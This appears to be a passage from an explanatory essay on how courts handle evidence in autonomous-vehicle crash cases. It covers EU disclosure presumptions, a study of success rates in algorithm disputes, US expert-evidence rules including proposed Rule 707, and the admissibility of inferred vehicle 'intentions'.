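Under the EU's new product liability directive, a claimant needs to present only enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible before a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

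A court can also require the company to present its evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way. A company that had to hand over several gigabytes of logs might therefore have to explain them too. It would have an incentive to choose the explanation that suits it best, so the claimant should ask for the logs as well.

The directive doesn't say exactly how much evidence makes a claim plausible, so national courts will have to decide. A pedestrian who remembers nothing after stepping off the kerb may have only the police report and photographs of the scene. If a court considers that too little, the pedestrian still faces the Catch-22 of needing evidence to obtain evidence, even though the directive requires less than full proof at this stage.

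Britain has no equivalent of this presumption. Pattinson and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an imaginary AV that hits a bollard near roadworks while its user is reading a book. The insurer and manufacturer both deny full liability, so the injured user has to go to court and may even have to prove that the car was driving itself. The recorded data should be enough to prove that, but it can't show whether a careful driver would have seen the bollard in the rain, and the user may have to pay for experts to find out.

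One alternative they discuss is to presume that an AV is responsible for any crash it is involved in unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This would put the burden of proof on the side that has the data. But AV companies and their insurers would at first have to pay for some crashes that weren't the AV's fault, and this might keep some manufacturers out of Britain.

### Does access to evidence decide cases?

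In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined 168 legal disputes over decisions made with algorithms in employment, credit and insurance, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms. None was about driving. For 121 cases that had ended, Stewart compared the outcomes with the quality of the explanation people had received and whether they had access to evidence about the system.

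| Explanation received | Successful with access to evidence | Successful without access |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |
| Total | 101 of 108 | 1 of 13 |

People with access to evidence nearly always succeeded, and those without it nearly always failed. The quality of the explanation made no visible difference in either group. (Another table in the same paper gives 101 of 109 and 1 of 11, which doesn't change the pattern.)

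The figures don't prove that access caused the success. Lawyers often turn down cases they can't prove, and people may drop a case if the evidence shows that nothing went wrong. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Each of these would make cases with access do better even if access had no effect. Stewart accepts this and describes the results as diagnostic.

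Stewart's classification of the cases may also have exaggerated the difference. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as having none if they could say only that it was biased. Vague claims are more likely to fail whatever evidence is available. One researcher did all the classification, and "success" included settlements of at least $50,000 as well as court victories and official findings.

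Most of the finished cases also involved government agencies or well-funded public interest groups, all of which had access. A person injured by a car is more likely to rely on a private lawyer. Outside cases against online platforms, which often have special legal protection, people with private lawyers succeeded in all 17 cases where they had access and in one of the eight where they did not. The difference is still large, but eight cases without access is a very small sample.

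Even people with only partial access to a system, who had just its outputs or could infer a pattern from them, succeeded in 56 of 58 finished cases. In one, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law found that a company's hiring software was rejecting older applicants, and the company settled for $365,000. This is encouraging for methods that infer a car's usual behavior from its driving, although the agency, like the regulator in the Trivago case, only had to prove a pattern.

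Stewart proposes letting people test an algorithm by changing its inputs, with a limit of 50 tests. The organisation would have to use the version of the software that made the original decision. A rejected job applicant could change the graduation year on the application and see whether the score rose. The equivalent for a car would be to move a pedestrian or remove a parked van and replay the scene. This takes much more work than editing a form because the simulator has to generate realistic sensor data for every change, so an injured person would probably still need an expert.

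### When will a court listen?

A court may refuse to consider evidence even after the injured person has obtained it. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering expert testimony to show that it will probably help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, and reliably applies a reliable method. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges may consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards exist for using it, and whether experts generally accept it. Some states rely mainly on general acceptance.

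These tests are written for human experts. A party that offers a computer's analysis without a human expert mainly has to show that the process produces accurate results. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the Rule 702 requirements to machine-generated evidence if a human expert would have to meet them to give the same evidence. It would exempt simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It isn't law, and under the usual timetable it couldn't take effect before December 2027.

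Under this rule, a company couldn't avoid the reliability tests by giving the jury an AI-written explanation of a crash instead of having its engineers testify. A basic speed reading might count as the output of a simple instrument, but a model's explanation of why the car braked almost certainly wouldn't.

Pattinson and colleagues explain that relevant evidence is generally admissible in English courts and that the judge decides how much weight to give it. The courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Until the law changed in 1999, prosecutors in criminal cases had to prove that the computer was working properly.

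The presumption contributed to the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters based on faulty accounts from the Horizon computer system. People without access to a system can rarely show what is wrong with it. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases. That review didn't cover civil claims, through which most crash victims would seek compensation.

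For an AV, the presumption should help mainly with records such as speed or the time of braking, and shouldn't make an explanation of those records more convincing. A computer can calculate a policy graph correctly and still attribute the wrong goal to the car, because an analyst chose the list of goals. But Pattinson and colleagues worry that a judge who doesn't know the technology may trust the whole output, especially if the claimant can't afford an expert to challenge it.

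They also compare post-hoc explanations to hearsay, in which a witness repeats what someone else said. An expert who presents such an explanation is reporting a method's estimate, not something anyone observed. The comparison is useful as a warning, but it isn't exact. The person quoted in hearsay isn't in court to be questioned, whereas a lawyer can question the expert about the method, and another expert can run it again with different settings.

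### An intention under cross-examination

An intention inferred from a policy graph would be hard to defend under the *Daubert* factors. Researchers have published the method and applied it to video game players and to recordings of human drivers. They haven't tested it on AVs whose goals they knew from the software, so its error rate is unknown. The 92.0% figure for the nuScenes car doesn't measure how often the inferred intentions are wrong.

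There is also no agreed standard for choosing the goals, the descriptions of the road or the commitment threshold, so two experts could calculate correctly from the same recordings and still give the jury opposite answers.

In cross-examination, a lawyer could ask why the threshold is 0.5, who wrote the list of goals and whether they had already seen the crash, and how many recorded moments were similar to this one. The lawyer could also bring up scene 1084, in which the vehicle braked to avoid another car but the method explained the braking as part of a lane change.

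Answers from soid would be easier to defend in court, because the other side's expert could run the same query on the same program and check the result. The opposing lawyer would have to challenge the log or the software version instead. Simulator replays are less exact, but an expert can measure how closely they reproduce the original crash. An intention quotient would be harder to defend, because a jury would need to accept the expert's model of the pedestrian and choice of alternative policies.

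Expert evidence must be reliable and must also help to settle something in dispute. A claimant doesn't have to prove the car's intention, so a judge could exclude even a reliable finding about it as irrelevant. Evidence of the driving that the finding is based on is more likely to be admitted. In product liability cases, US courts often admit evidence of other incidents to show a defect or the company's knowledge of one, if the incidents were substantially similar. The descriptions in a policy graph offer one way to define "similar", but lawyers could dispute them. A company would probably object to treating passes on a dry, empty road as similar to a pass in heavy rain with a bus alongside.

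Federal judges can also exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. The word "intention" creates that danger. Jurors who hear that a car had an 85% intention to ignore pedestrians may wrongly think that it saw the victim and chose not to stop, or that there is an 85% chance it meant to hit someone. A judge could explain the mistake, but jurors might still remember the word and the number better than the explanation.

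The expert can avoid the problem by giving the jury the counts. For example, the expert could testify that the car failed to brake in 39 of 110 encounters with pedestrians, and show a few of the recordings. The company's lawyer could then go through the 39 encounters and argue that in some of them the pedestrian was standing well clear of the road, which jurors can follow and judge for themselves.
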